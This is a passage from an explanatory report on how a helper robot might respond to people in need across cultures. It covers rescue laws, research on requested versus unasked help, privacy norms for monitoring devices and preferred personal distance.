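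A sense of duty can also make helping less appealing. Patricia Kanngiesser and her co-authors told 686 children aged 6 to 11, in five cultural contexts, stories in which someone helped or shared either spontaneously or after a request. The children thought helping after a request was less desirable and less satisfying. The size of the difference varied between cultures and mostly stayed the same with age.

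Some researchers go further and describe whole cultures as based on duties or on rights. Wainryb (2005), in *Moral Development in Culture*, objects that this hides disagreement within each culture, especially between people with more and less power. She cites a 2002 analysis of many earlier studies that found the differences between individualist and collectivist societies to be neither large nor systematic. American children care about other people's welfare as well as their own freedom, and people everywhere argue about which should come first. Her objection doesn't refute the 1990 averages, but it is a good reason not to assume that a particular Indian visitor to the lobby shares the average Indian view.

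### Laws that require people to help

Rescue laws fall into two kinds. A duty-to-rescue law punishes people who fail to help in an emergency, while a Good Samaritan law protects helpers if something goes wrong. Many places have both.

| Place | When a person must help | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 323c | In an accident, common danger or emergency, if help is necessary and reasonable to expect | One year in prison or a fine |
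| France, article 223-6 | When someone is in peril and helping poses no risk to the helper or others | Five years in prison and a €75,000 fine |
| Switzerland, article 128 | When someone's life is in immediate danger, or the person caused the injury, if help is reasonable to expect | Three years in prison or a monetary penalty |
| Vermont | When the person knows that someone faces grave physical harm and can help without danger | $100 fine |
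| Most other US states | No general duty towards strangers | None |
| China, article 184 | No duty in this article, which protects rescuers | None |

Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998) makes it an offence not to help when help can reasonably be expected, which is mainly when a person can give it without substantial danger and without neglecting other important duties. The *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) also punishes anyone who prevents or hinders others from helping, and German law has a similar rule. None of these laws covers a dropped pen, so they can't directly explain the differences between Levine's cities.

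In a well-known German case from October 2016, an elderly man collapsed beside the cash machines in the lobby of a bank in Essen, and security cameras recorded customers walking around him or stepping over him. Eventually one customer called for help, but the man died in hospital some days later. Three of the others told the court that they had thought he was a homeless man sleeping. The court convicted them anyway and fined them between €2,400 and €3,600, according to Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue*. Medical evidence indicated that earlier help would not have saved him, but the offence is failing to help, whatever the outcome.

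The customers' explanation resembles the uncertainty that made Niiya's Japanese participants hold back from helping. It was no defence in Essen, because anyone unsure whether a man on the floor is asleep or dying can bend down and ask him.

French law also requires people to prevent a serious crime against someone's physical safety if they can do so immediately and without risk. Dalloz Actualité (2015) covers a case about a fatal attack in 1999. The judges noted that a man at the scene had walked on while the victim lay on the ground, without trying to stop the fight or even calling for help.

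American common law, which judges develop through their decisions, generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. Exceptions apply to people who caused the danger, people who have already begun a rescue, and certain relationships, such as that between a hotel and its guests. Defenders of the rule argue that the state should stop people from harming others but should not force them to do good. They also point out how hard it would be to choose whom to prosecute. For example, most bystanders to the street conflicts filmed in three cities did not intervene, and it would make little sense to charge them all. Supporters of a duty reply that a phone call takes almost no effort and can save a life.

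Vermont's law addresses some of these objections. It requires only reasonable assistance, and none if others are already helping. It also protects helpers from civil claims unless they are grossly negligent or expect payment. Its $100 fine is a weak threat, so the law may matter more as a statement of what people owe one another.

Americans in the 1990 study thought people had a moral duty to save a stranger's life, although most states do not legally require it. An engineer who inferred American norms from American law would underestimate what Americans think a bystander should do.

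### China from Peng Yu to article 184

In China, the public debate has been mainly about the fear of being sued for helping. In November 2006, a woman in her sixties named Xu Shoulan fell at a bus stop in Nanjing and broke a bone. Peng Yu, a young man who had just stepped off a bus, helped her up and went with her to hospital. She sued him, claiming he had knocked her down, and he replied that he had only been helping.

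In September 2007 a district court ordered Peng to pay about 45,900 yuan, 40% of her losses. The judge thought it was common sense that an innocent man would have tried to catch whoever had knocked her over, or would have left once her family arrived. This reasoning alarmed people more than the sum did, because the court had treated kindness as a sign of guilt. For a passer-by who saw even a 1% chance of the same outcome, the expected loss from stopping to help would be about 459 yuan.

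The two sides settled during the appeal and kept the terms private. In January 2012, a Nanjing official told a state magazine that Peng had admitted colliding with Xu. If so, the court may have reached the right result by bad reasoning. But by then people had been citing the case for more than four years as a reason not to help someone who had fallen.

On 13 October 2011, a van ran over two-year-old Wang Yue in a market street in Foshan, and a second vehicle hit her as she lay there. A security camera recorded 18 people passing without helping. The nineteenth, a scrap collector named Chen Xianmei, moved her to the side of the road and found her mother. The girl died eight days later.

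Many people in China saw the footage as proof of moral decline, and others blamed the Peng Yu judgment. Neither explanation is certain, because the recording does not show why each person walked on, and some of them said they had not noticed her. The footage became famous because it was so extreme, which makes it poor evidence of how often people in China help. Shanghai had ranked eighth out of 23 cities for helping strangers in Levine's street experiments in the 1990s, before either case.

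The two main proposals in the debate were to punish passers-by who did nothing, as Germany and France do, and to protect those who stopped to help. Lawmakers chose to protect helpers. Shenzhen introduced local rules in August 2013 that require anyone who accuses a helper of causing an injury to prove it. A national rule took effect in October 2017 and became article 184 of the Civil Code in 2021. It exempts anyone who voluntarily gives emergency help from civil liability for harm the help causes to the recipient.

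An earlier draft of China's law left helpers liable for gross negligence. Supporters of this exception worried that reckless rescuers could do serious harm. Opponents feared that helpers would end up back in court arguing over what counted as gross negligence. Lawmakers removed the exception shortly before the vote, so Chinese helpers have broader protection on paper than those in Vermont.

Yet article 184 would probably not have protected Peng Yu. Xu claimed that he had knocked her down, not that he had injured her while helping her up, and the article doesn't cover harm done before a rescue begins. Shenzhen's rule on proof fits his case better, though video of the bus stop would have been more useful.

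It is also hard to tell whether the national law made people more willing to help. It took effect everywhere on the same day, so researchers have no unaffected area to compare. Prosperity, cameras and public campaigns were changing too. Comparing Shenzhen with similar cities before and after 2013 would be more informative, but only with counts of how often people helped in emergencies. The fear of false accusations has not disappeared. In the 2025 WeChat study, people in China still gave it as a reason for leaving a lost wallet alone.

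This fear also exists outside China. In France, a member of parliament asked the government to protect rescuers better, noting that only about 4% of people survive a life-threatening emergency such as a cardiac arrest in a public place. The reply, published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, cited the penalty for failing to help. A 2020 French law frees volunteers from civil liability for harm they cause while giving first aid, except for gross or intentional fault. The duty to help had evidently not removed the fear of being sued for helping badly.

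### Who is responsible when a robot sees an emergency

Suppose the man in the lobby collapses at night, when only the robot is there. None of the rescue laws above mentions machines. The German offence is an intentional refusal to help, according to *Failure to Provide Assistance*, a guide by the law firm MTR Legal, and the French one requires a person to hold back voluntarily. A robot isn't a legal person and has no intentions that a court would recognise, so it can't commit either offence.

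The people around the robot can still be responsible. If an operator watching its live video from a control room sees the man fall and does nothing, the law may apply to her much as it would to a bystander. French courts have convicted doctors who learned of an emergency by telephone and refused to act, so being elsewhere is not always an excuse. If nobody is watching, there may be no one who knew of the danger and chose to ignore it.

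The company that runs the building may have a separate duty. American businesses open to the public must generally take reasonable steps to help a customer once they know, or have reason to know, that he is ill or injured. Article 1198 of China's Civil Code makes the operators of places such as hotels, banks and shopping centres responsible for reasonable safety on their premises.

A robot could make such a duty harder to avoid. If its camera detects a man on the floor at 2 a.m. and nobody checks on him until 7, his lawyer could argue that the company had reason to know at 2 that he needed help. A cautious company might therefore buy a robot that can't detect falls, which would protect the company but wouldn't get the man help any sooner.

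For the manufacturer, the more likely issue is product liability, the responsibility for harm caused by a defective product. A floor-cleaning robot that fails to call an ambulance is probably not defective, because nobody buys it for that purpose. A care robot sold as a fall detector could be. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2014) that as sellers gain more information about their products and more control over them after the sale, they may owe more to the people those products endanger. His argument concerns dangers that products create, so it would have to be extended to cover a heart attack that merely happens in front of a robot.

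Since 2018, the European Union has required new car models to have eCall, a system that automatically dials the emergency number 112 after a serious crash. The rule puts the duty on manufacturers and specifies the emergency, so courts don't have to assess a car's knowledge or intent. But eCall responds to crashes of the car it is installed in, and no comparable general rule requires a robot to report a stranger's collapse.

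### Why calling for help is usually enough

Most duty-to-rescue laws require only what a person can reasonably do, which for someone without medical training is often a phone call. The French article expressly allows people to help either by acting themselves or by getting someone else to come. Under the law in Minnesota, another American state with a duty to help, reasonable assistance may include contacting the police or medical services.

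French courts have held that people can't just call for help when the danger requires them to step in themselves, or to do both. Someone who could safely pull a child out of a shallow pond, for example, can't just phone the fire brigade. A similar argument could apply to the operator of a robot that carries a defibrillator, a device that can restart a normal heartbeat, if the robot passes a man in cardiac arrest.

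But calling is much less likely to injure anyone. If the robot lifts the man and damages his spine, Good Samaritan laws may not protect the company. Vermont's protection excludes helpers who expect payment, which could rule out a company that charges for the robot's services. Article 184 covers people who help voluntarily, and Chinese courts would have to decide whether that includes a firm whose machine acted automatically.

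The robot must also stay out of rescuers' way. In a worked exercise from UNJF, a French online law course, a parked car blocks firefighters for ten minutes on their way to a sick man. The driver had parked before the man fell ill, so the obstruction was probably not intentional and the driver probably not guilty. An operator whose robot stalls in a doorway might have the same defence, but not if he ignored paramedics who asked him to move it.

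People may expect more of the robot than the law requires. In research that Sachdeva and colleagues describe, both Indian and American participants were more impressed by a passer-by who prevented a robbery than by a police officer who did, because the officer was only doing his job. A robot introduced to visitors as a helper may likewise get little credit for calling an ambulance and a lot of blame for failing to.

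In a life-threatening emergency, the robot should call for help by default in every locale, even where no law requires it. The Indian and American participants agreed about these cases, and a call satisfies most duty-to-rescue laws. The number it calls should depend on the locale: 112 in Germany, 911 in the United States and 120 for an ambulance in China.

Helping someone pick up dropped papers is a harder case, because rescue laws don't apply to it and the two groups disagreed about whether minor help is a duty.

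## Help that nobody asked for

Most research on helping strangers measures what helpers do and reveals little about how recipients feel. The man in the lobby might be grateful to a robot that picks up his papers, or he might feel it treated him as helpless. Psychologists have studied such reactions mainly by comparing requested and unrequested help.

Jiang and colleagues (2018) write that people from collectivist backgrounds benefit more from unasked support than from support they requested, while people from individualist backgrounds benefit equally from both. Researchers usually make mild claims like this one, which doesn't mention resentment. A common but stronger claim is that people in collectivist cultures welcome unasked help and people in individualist cultures resent it. If that is true, a robot should step in sooner in Shanghai than in Chicago.

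### The cost of asking

Kim, Sherman and Taylor (2008), in *Culture and Social Support*, reviewed studies in which Asians and Asian Americans sought less support than European Americans when under stress. They considered three explanations. People might not need to ask because others notice their needs, they might think everyone should solve their own problems, or they might worry that asking would burden others, invite criticism or make them lose face. Asian Americans agreed more than European Americans with all three, but only the last explained why they asked less.

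In one of these studies, one member of a couple prepared a stressful speech while the other worked on an easy or a difficult puzzle. A hidden camera showed that Asian Americans asked for more support when their partner had the easy puzzle, while European Americans asked equally often in both cases. The Asian Americans seem to have considered how much trouble a request would cause their partner.

Worry about relationships may be only part of the explanation. *Cultural differences in social support seeking* reports that Japanese participants also felt less sympathy for people in need than European Americans did, and that this helped explain why they sought less support.

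People who dislike asking for help don't necessarily want to be helped without asking, although researchers sometimes confuse these preferences. In a 2007 experiment, students had to give a speech and do mental arithmetic. Beforehand, some wrote a letter asking people close to them for advice and support, and others wrote about a group they felt close to. Asian Americans had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol after writing about the group, and European Americans had lower levels after writing the letter. *Did you really need to ask?* later described this as a comparison of requested and unsolicited support, but nobody in the experiment received unsolicited help.

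Implicit support, as Kim and her co-authors define it, is the comfort of thinking about a group, or of spending time with friends without mentioning a problem. Someone who keeps a friend company during a money crisis gives this kind of support. Paying the friend's overdue bill without a word is unasked help, and a robot that picks up a man's papers is doing something much closer to that.

### Experiments with asked-for and unasked help

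In *Interpreting a Helping Hand*, Mojaverian and Kim (2013) compared unasked help with help that people requested. In their first experiment, students worked on a stressful task alongside someone working for the researchers who posed as another participant with expertise in the subject. Some students could ask this person for help, while others received help before they could ask. Asian Americans reported less stress, better moods and more confidence in their academic ability when the help came unasked. European Americans showed little difference.

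In the second experiment, participants read about problems such as struggling to pay their expenses, and imagined a sister giving them advice, either at their request or unprompted. Again, Asian Americans expected to feel better after advice they hadn't asked for than after advice they had requested, while European Americans expected little difference.

The proposed explanation is that unasked help spares people the worry of imposing and shows that the helper cares. But it can also imply that the recipient couldn't have managed alone. In her doctoral dissertation, *Helping to Inspire* (2014), Mojaverian suggests that European Americans may be more likely to take it that way because they more often think of ability as fixed.

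For the dissertation, 75 Asian American and 100 European American students read about a student stuck on a worksheet. In one version the student raised her hand and a teaching assistant helped her, and in another the assistant stopped at her desk and helped unprompted. A third version had no help. These are the average ratings for the two versions with help, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Asian Americans: asked | Asian Americans: unasked | European Americans: asked | European Americans: unasked |
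|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's effectiveness | 5.24 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.77 |
| Overall liking and respect for the assistant | 5.48 | 6.07 | 6.01 | 5.92 |
| Student's motivation | 5.56 | 5.22 | 5.66 | 4.64 |

Asian Americans thought more highly of the assistant who stepped in unasked, while European Americans rated the two assistants about the same. The difference between the groups was modest, accounting for about 4% of the variation in each rating.

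European Americans also rated the student as a full point less motivated when she had not asked for help. That could mean they thought less of someone who received unasked help, but raising a hand is itself a sign of motivation. The difference between the two groups on this rating was not statistically significant either. Participants were judging someone else's situation, so their ratings may not show how they would feel about being helped themselves.

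In Mojaverian's next experiment, the help was real, and the cultural difference disappeared. She asked 71 Asian American and 52 European American students to animate an underwater scene in Scratch, a simple programming tool, using instructions with two deliberately confusing passages. The experimenter either helped with those passages unprompted, stayed in the room to answer questions, or left the students to work alone. All the students then made a project of their own without help.

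Students who received unasked help finished the first task in about 6.5 minutes, compared with 9.5 minutes for those who could ask for help and 12 minutes for those working alone. But the students who could ask went on to make the most creative and complex projects, whichever group they belonged to. Perhaps they learned more by working out what they didn't understand. A quarter of them never asked a question, so the benefit may have come partly from struggling with the instructions.

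In both groups, the type of help had no detectable effect on how motivated students felt or how they rated the experimenter. But only 90 students were in the two conditions with help available, so the experiment had roughly an even chance of missing a cultural difference as large as the one in the ratings of the teaching assistant.

### Why Japanese helpers wait

People in Japan may prefer unasked help yet hesitate to give it. In *Solicitation matters*, Hashimoto, Ohashi and Yamaguchi (2022) asked Japanese and American participants to imagine a family member or close friend in a stressful situation. Japanese participants hesitated to help unasked even when they recognised the need, while Americans did not. When the other person asked, both groups were equally ready to help. In a statement from Osaka Metropolitan University, Hashimoto attributes the hesitation to the lack of a clear request,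 not to a lack of sympathy.

Niiya and colleagues found that cultures differ little in helping strangers once the need is clear. In Hashimoto's study, the need was also clear, but the Japanese participants still hesitated to help without a request. The relationship may explain the difference, since a person might know a friend well enough to expect her to ask.

People who hesitate to offer unrequested help may still be glad to receive it. A robot modelled on the behaviour of Japanese helpers would wait for a request, while one based on the feelings of Asian American students would help without being asked.

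The kind of help may also matter. *Culture and social support provision* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2012) surveyed people about the previous 24 hours and found that European Americans reported comforting others more often than helping with the problem, while Japanese participants reported the reverse. *Social Support in Two Cultures* points out that some earlier comparisons of requested and unrequested support did not separate practical help from comfort. A person who welcomes unrequested sympathy might still object to someone rearranging her finances, and most robots offer practical help.

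### Owing a favour

Someone may turn down a free coffee from a stranger because accepting it would make her feel she owed him something. This feeling of indebtedness could make unasked help unwelcome even when it is useful, because the recipient, unlike someone who asks for a favour, did not choose to take on the debt.

Indebtedness could also reverse the common claim about collectivism. Kim and colleagues describe relationships in collectivist cultures as carrying stronger obligations. If so, unasked help from a stranger might be especially uncomfortable there, because the recipient may never be able to repay it. A sister's advice is different because the recipient has years to return the favour. Mojaverian's dissertation experiments measured motivation and opinions of the helper, not indebtedness, so they can't show whether this idea is right.

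People don't need to repay a machine, which could make its help easier to accept. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues, 2025), 20 people built a three-dimensional puzzle with a robot arm that fetched pieces. The researchers hid one piece so that participants would have to ask a person outside the room for help. Participants waited an average of 2.1 minutes between realising they needed help and asking for it, and two never asked.

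In interviews afterwards, 11 participants were open to getting such help from a robot, but only six were open to getting it from a person. Some still worried about bothering the robot or being judged, though none had received this kind of help from a robot.

The cultural difference in the 2013 experiments may therefore be smaller when the helper is a machine. If Asian Americans felt better after unasked help because they didn't have to impose on anyone, they may not mind asking a machine. Unasked help from a machine is also a weaker sign that anybody cares about them, though it can still imply that they are incompetent.

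### Unasked help from AI at work

In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) tested whether American workers find AI help threatening. In their first experiment, 761 full-time workers imagined preparing a client presentation. They either asked for help or received an unprompted message offering it, and the helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor.

A second experiment, with 571 workers, used an imaginary PowerPoint assistant and two kinds of unasked help. The assistant either offered to work on ideas and waited for permission, or had already used the worker's data to draft a presentation.

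Participants rated five statements about feeling threatened, such as whether the helper made them question their competence, and four about whether they would accept the help. Both scales run from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Helper and type of help | Feeling of threat | Willingness to accept help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Colleague, asked | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| First | Colleague, unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
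| First | ChatGPT, asked | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| First | ChatGPT, unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| Second | PowerPoint assistant, asked | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Second | PowerPoint assistant, unasked offer | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Second | PowerPoint assistant, unasked draft | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Unasked help felt more threatening whether it came from the AI or the colleague, and participants were less willing to accept it. But the effect of AI help was fairly small, about a quarter of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the second. Average threat scores also stayed below 3, on the "disagree" side of the scale, and participants were still more willing than unwilling to accept help.

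Help from Taylor, a colleague, was much less threatening than help from ChatGPT when the worker had asked for it, but about equally threatening when the worker hadn't. Harari and Amir think that requested help is normally comfortable because people are used to exchanging favours with colleagues, and that this doesn't fully carry over to AI.

Waiting for permission did not measurably reduce the threat, possibly because an offer and a finished draft both implied that the worker needed help. For the robot in the lobby, this suggests that asking "Would you like some help?" could feel as threatening as picking up the papers. But the finding may not apply there, because a client presentation tests professional skill in a way that dropping a folder does not.

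Feeling threatened only partly explains why workers were less willing to accept help. In the first experiment, each extra point of threat was associated with a 0.42-point fall in willingness. Unasked help from ChatGPT raised threat by 0.33 points, which would account for about 0.14 points of the 0.52-point drop in willingness. The rest must have other causes, such as annoyance at the interruption.

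In both experiments, the workers who asked for help presumably wanted it, while those who received unasked help may not have. The second group's lower willingness could simply reflect less desire for help. It would be better to tell everyone that they were stuck and wanted help, then vary whether they had asked for it.

These experiments give some support to the claim that people in individualist cultures dislike unasked help. But they included only workers in the United States, so they can't show that Americans dislike it more than people in other countries do. Harari and Amir call for cross-cultural studies.

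### American and Chinese views of a robot's initiative

Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about imagined robots that carry supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or help people move around. Caregivers in all three countries generally viewed the robots favourably, and most of the statistical effects were small. The study didn't compare requested and unrequested help, but it cites an earlier experiment as evidence that some people in the United States and China prefer proactive robots and others prefer passive ones.

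The original study is more complicated. Li, Milani and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots’ Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (2019), surveyed 301 people in the United States and 435 in China online. Participants rated what a home robot should do in 15 situations, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three of the six situations in the published results involve a choice between acting and holding back:

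| Situation | Robot's action | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner guest may be allergic to the food | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| Dinner guest may be allergic to the food | Do nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| Fire or burst pipe while the owner is in the bathroom | Go straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| Fire or burst pipe while the owner is in the bathroom | Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
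| Payment details missing from a grocery order | Ask the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| Payment details missing from a grocery order | Find them in past orders | 3.72 | 4.47 |

Chinese participants were more comfortable with a robot that looked up payment details on its own. But the owner had already asked it to buy groceries, so the robot was taking initiative in carrying out a request. In the two situations closest to unasked help, the allergy and the bathroom emergency, American participants were keener for the robot to step in, which is the opposite of what the common claim predicts.

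Some of these differences may come from how people used the rating scale. The Chinese averages were often closer to the middle, and a preference for moderate answers would make the countries look different even if their opinions were the same. This could explain the grocery result, because people in both countries preferred the robot to ask. It explains the emergency results less well, because Americans preferred the robot to go straight in, while Chinese participants slightly preferred it to knock.

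Other differences between the samples may matter too. Li and colleagues note that food allergies are less common in Asia, so Chinese participants may have thought the guest was in less danger. The American participants were also about ten years older on average. In both countries, the favourite response to the allergy was to speak privately to the owner, so a robot could use that as its default in either country.

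This is the closest of these studies to a cross-cultural test of unasked help from a machine, but it didn't compare the same help with and without a request. To make that comparison, a study would need to have the same robot give identical help, both asked and unasked, to people in several countries, with the need equally obvious each time. It should also record individual values, because Londoño and colleagues cite a study in which people's own cultural values predicted how readily they included robots socially, while their nationality did not.

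### How far the student results carry

The claim that collectivists welcome unasked help relies heavily on Asian American students. The students in Mojaverian's dissertation experiments averaged about 19 years old and took introductory psychology at one Californian university. In the classroom study, 54 of the 75 Asian Americans were born in the United States. An 80-year-old in Osaka may not share their preference for unasked help, and it is even weaker evidence about people in Egypt or Brazil.

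There is better evidence that Asians and Asian Americans are reluctant to ask for help. Kim and colleagues cite studies of adults outside universities, as well as comparisons with people in Korea and Japan. People living in Asia and Asian immigrants differed more from European Americans than later generations of Asian Americans did. But these studies are mostly about support from friends and family. They also can't establish that collectivism is the cause, especially as Japan and the United States score almost the same on the newer index.

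The other half of the claim, that individualists resent unrequested help, has less support. European Americans in the 2013 experiments cared little whether they had asked for help, and the American workers in the AI experiments were only somewhat less willing to accept unrequested help. Neither result would justify designing a robot to ignore Americans who are struggling.

A robot could make it easier to ask for help instead of guessing from a person's culture whether they want it. It could stop within reach of the man in the lobby and light up a help button, without speaking to him or touching his papers. That would suit someone who dislikes help they didn't ask for, and it might suit someone who hates to impose on people. But some people won't ask even a machine, and the robot can help them only if it watches closely enough to notice that they are in trouble.

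## Privacy and personal space around a machine that watches in order to help

A robot that watches for people in trouble also watches them the rest of the time. To notice an old woman lying on her kitchen floor, it has to monitor the kitchen day and night, even if she never asked to be observed.

Suppose the woman lives alone and falls twice a year. To catch those two falls, the robot watches her for 8,760 hours, and nearly everything it records is cooking, dozing and conversation. If its software raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours, it will also send about nine false alerts a year. Bending down to feed the cat might trigger one. If all 11 alerts include pictures, most of the pictures will show whoever receives them her daily life.

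*Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, a review of research on elder care, cites earlier work in which people see a loss of privacy as justified when the alternative is a loss of safety. But the choice is rarely that stark, because a motion sensor may detect a fall without taking a picture. According to *User Perception of Smart Home Surveillance*, a review of studies of adults aged 50 and over, people accepted environmental and motion sensors most readily and found cameras and smart speakers invasive. Some participants eventually forgot the sensors were there. Forgetting them may make the sensors easier to live with, but it also means someone who agreed to them may not realise months later that they are still recording.

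### Who may learn about a fall

According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's drinking but not tell the patient's employer. *Alexa, Do Not Say That in Front of my Boss!* (Warin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists the five features that define a flow: its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the information passes.

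When the robot detects a fall, it is the sender and the woman is the subject. The other three features depend on whom it tells:

| Recipient | Type of information | Possible condition of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The woman herself | "You seem to have fallen. Shall I call someone?" | None |
| Her daughter | Time and room, and whether her mother answered | The woman agreed beforehand, or does not answer within a minute |
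| Her doctor | Dates of her falls and how long she lay on the floor | The woman agreed, and the doctor keeps it confidential |
| The robot's maker | Video of the fall, to improve the software | Separate permission, which she can withdraw |

Changing one feature can make an acceptable flow of information unacceptable. If the daughter has been pressing her mother to move into a care home, an alert meant to bring help also becomes evidence in that argument. If a grandson appears in the video, the information is also about him, and he may never have agreed to be recorded.

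Frik, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Who Cares?*, asked 761 people in the United States whether smart-home devices should share information about guests, domestic workers and other bystanders. Their answers depended most on who would receive the information and for what purpose. Participants also found it more appropriate to share a log of someone's interactions with a device than audio or video, so a line of text about a fall would probably be easier to accept than a recording of it.

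Asking the woman first would keep most false alarms from reaching anyone else. If she doesn't answer, the robot could alert her daughter, and in a life-threatening emergency it should call an ambulance wherever she lives. Sending video to the maker does not help her while she is on the floor, so agreeing to the alerts should not count as agreeing to share the video.

As with helping, survey answers about these flows are not norms, and *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) criticises researchers for equating the two. It also quotes Nissenbaum's warning that norms may reflect "the oppressive victories of some interests over others". For instance, if most middle-aged people thought frail parents should accept cameras, that would not settle what the parents are owed.

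### What people let a machine reveal

The psychologist Irwin Altman argued in *Privacy Regulation* (1977) that people everywhere need to control how open they are to others, but that how they do it varies by culture. The Mehinacu of central Brazil lived in communal houses with little privacy, but could withdraw along hidden paths into the forest. In Java, where neighbours walked in and out of thin-walled houses, people protected themselves by speaking softly and concealing their feelings. Altman relied on anthropologists' descriptions, which are better evidence that the methods vary than that the need is universal. Still, his argument suggests that a robot could intrude in different ways in different places, such as by following someone through a bedroom door or by announcing her medication in front of a guest.

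In 2025, Warin and colleagues studied announcements of this kind with 944 smart-speaker owners in Germany and Singapore. Each participant imagined being in several situations, alone or with a partner, friend, coworker or boss, and chose one of three replies from the speaker. For example, after a request to transfer a child's allowance, the speaker could confirm the transfer, add that the sum was $25, or read out the account numbers as well.

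In some situations the speaker's reply would contradict a lie the user had just told, such as claiming to be busy to avoid a dinner. The table shows how several factors changed the odds of choosing a more revealing reply. A figure below 1 means people preferred to reveal less.

| Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Germany compared with Singapore, no lie | 0.82 |
| Germany compared with Singapore, user lying | 0.61 |
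| Boss present compared with partner, at equal closeness | 0.70 |
| User lying compared with no lie, in Germany | 0.41 |
| Health compared with bus times | 0.20 |
| Money compared with bus times | 0.15 |

Germans were more guarded than Singaporeans, but the subject of the conversation mattered far more than the country. Anyone relying on a general questionnaire would have expected the opposite difference between the countries, because Singaporeans expressed slightly more concern about privacy (5.89 out of 7, compared with 5.73 in Germany). Yet they let the speaker reveal more.

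Which country's participants preferred the more revealing reply depended on the situation. For a medicine reminder with a friend or boss present, participants in Singapore most often chose the least revealing reply, while those in Germany most often chose the middle one. These are only the most frequent answers, but a company that made its care robot more talkative for Singapore could misjudge how much people there want it to say about their medication. The participants all had jobs and lived with partners, so their answers are weak evidence about an old woman living alone.

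Warin and colleagues also gave the situations to three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which newer models have since overtaken. Telling the models that the user was in Germany or Singapore made no detectable difference to their choices. The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that the models apply a Western standard everywhere. When the user was alone at home and transferred the allowance, Singaporeans most often wanted the fullest reply and Germans the barest, but all three models usually chose the middle one for both countries.

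A larger survey shows why comfort with a device is a poor measure of whether people want protection from it. *My Best Friend's Husband Sees and Knows Everything* (Despres, Ayala Constantino and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,459 people: 347 in Germany, 383 in Mexico, 358 in the United Kingdom and 371 in the United States. Participants in Mexico were more likely to be comfortable with smart-home devices but also more likely to take precautions around them. This fits Altman's idea, since people may relax around a camera because they have their own ways of managing it. The German figures need particular caution, because 320 of the 347 participants there answered in English and the rest in Spanish.

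Attitudes to being watched also depend on what happens to the recording. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) compared ordinary traffic surveillance with AI surveillance, and with AI surveillance that publicly shames offenders. These are the average ratings of how transparent each seemed:

| Type of surveillance | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.02 | 4.91 | 4.89 |
| AI | 5.07 | 4.25 | 4.26 |
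| AI with public shaming | 5.05 | 3.85 | 4.02 |

Ratings of conventional surveillance hardly differed between China, Europe and the United States. When AI was added, ratings fell in Europe and the United States but not in China. Acceptance also differed between regions, but the type of surveillance affected it more. By Nissenbaum's reasoning, these findings don't carry over directly to a kitchen, because drivers expect the police to enforce speed limits but people don't expect the police to watch them cook.

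### How close a robot may come

A robot that sees someone in trouble must also decide how near to go. *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski et al., 2017) is the largest comparison of the distances people prefer to keep from each other. In 2013, 8,943 people in 42 countries looked at a drawing of two figures 220 cm apart. They imagined being one of the figures and marked how near a stranger, an acquaintance or someone close to them could come before a conversation became uncomfortable.

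MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) gives some national averages for the distance people prefer to keep from strangers. Argentines accepted the shortest distance, about 79 cm, and Romanians wanted the longest, about 140 cm. The United States came 13th with about 89 cm, just ahead of Germany.

The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the world into "contact" cultures, including Arab, Latin American and southern European ones, and more distant "noncontact" cultures in northern Europe, North America and Asia. The results fit this division poorly. Saudi Arabia was among the five countries that wanted the most distance, and Austria was among the five that wanted the least. Austria's neighbour Hungary wanted more distance than any country except Romania. A country's favouritism towards in-groups, used as a measure of collectivism, did not predict distance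 from strangers. Temperature did: people in warmer countries preferred to stand closer, by about 8 cm for every 10 degrees.

Individuals within a country also differ a lot. *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* reports that Croatians in the same study preferred an average distance of 109 cm from a stranger, with a standard deviation of 29 cm. If the answers followed a bell curve, two Croatians picked at random would differ by about 32 cm on average, three times the gap between Argentina and the United States. The figures also come from marks participants made on paper rather than from observed behaviour, and they may be out of date, because preferred distances rose by about half worldwide during the COVID-19 pandemic.

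Experiments with robots give only patchy support for copying these national differences. Eresha and colleagues' *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots* (2013) found that Germans and Arabs expected different distances between themselves and a stationary robot, but their follow-up with moving robots was inconclusive. In a 2014 online survey about a robot approaching a group, Joosse and colleagues found that Chinese participants accepted closer approaches than Americans did, while Argentines answered much like Americans. Hall's scheme would have predicted that Argentines would prefer closeness and Chinese participants would prefer distance.

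Instead of relying on national averages for preferred distance, a robot could stop about 1.5 metres away and let the person call it closer. For most people, this would delay help by only a few seconds. An unconscious person could not call the robot, but it would have little reason to keep a conversational distance from her.

### A cleaning robot in Germany and Japan

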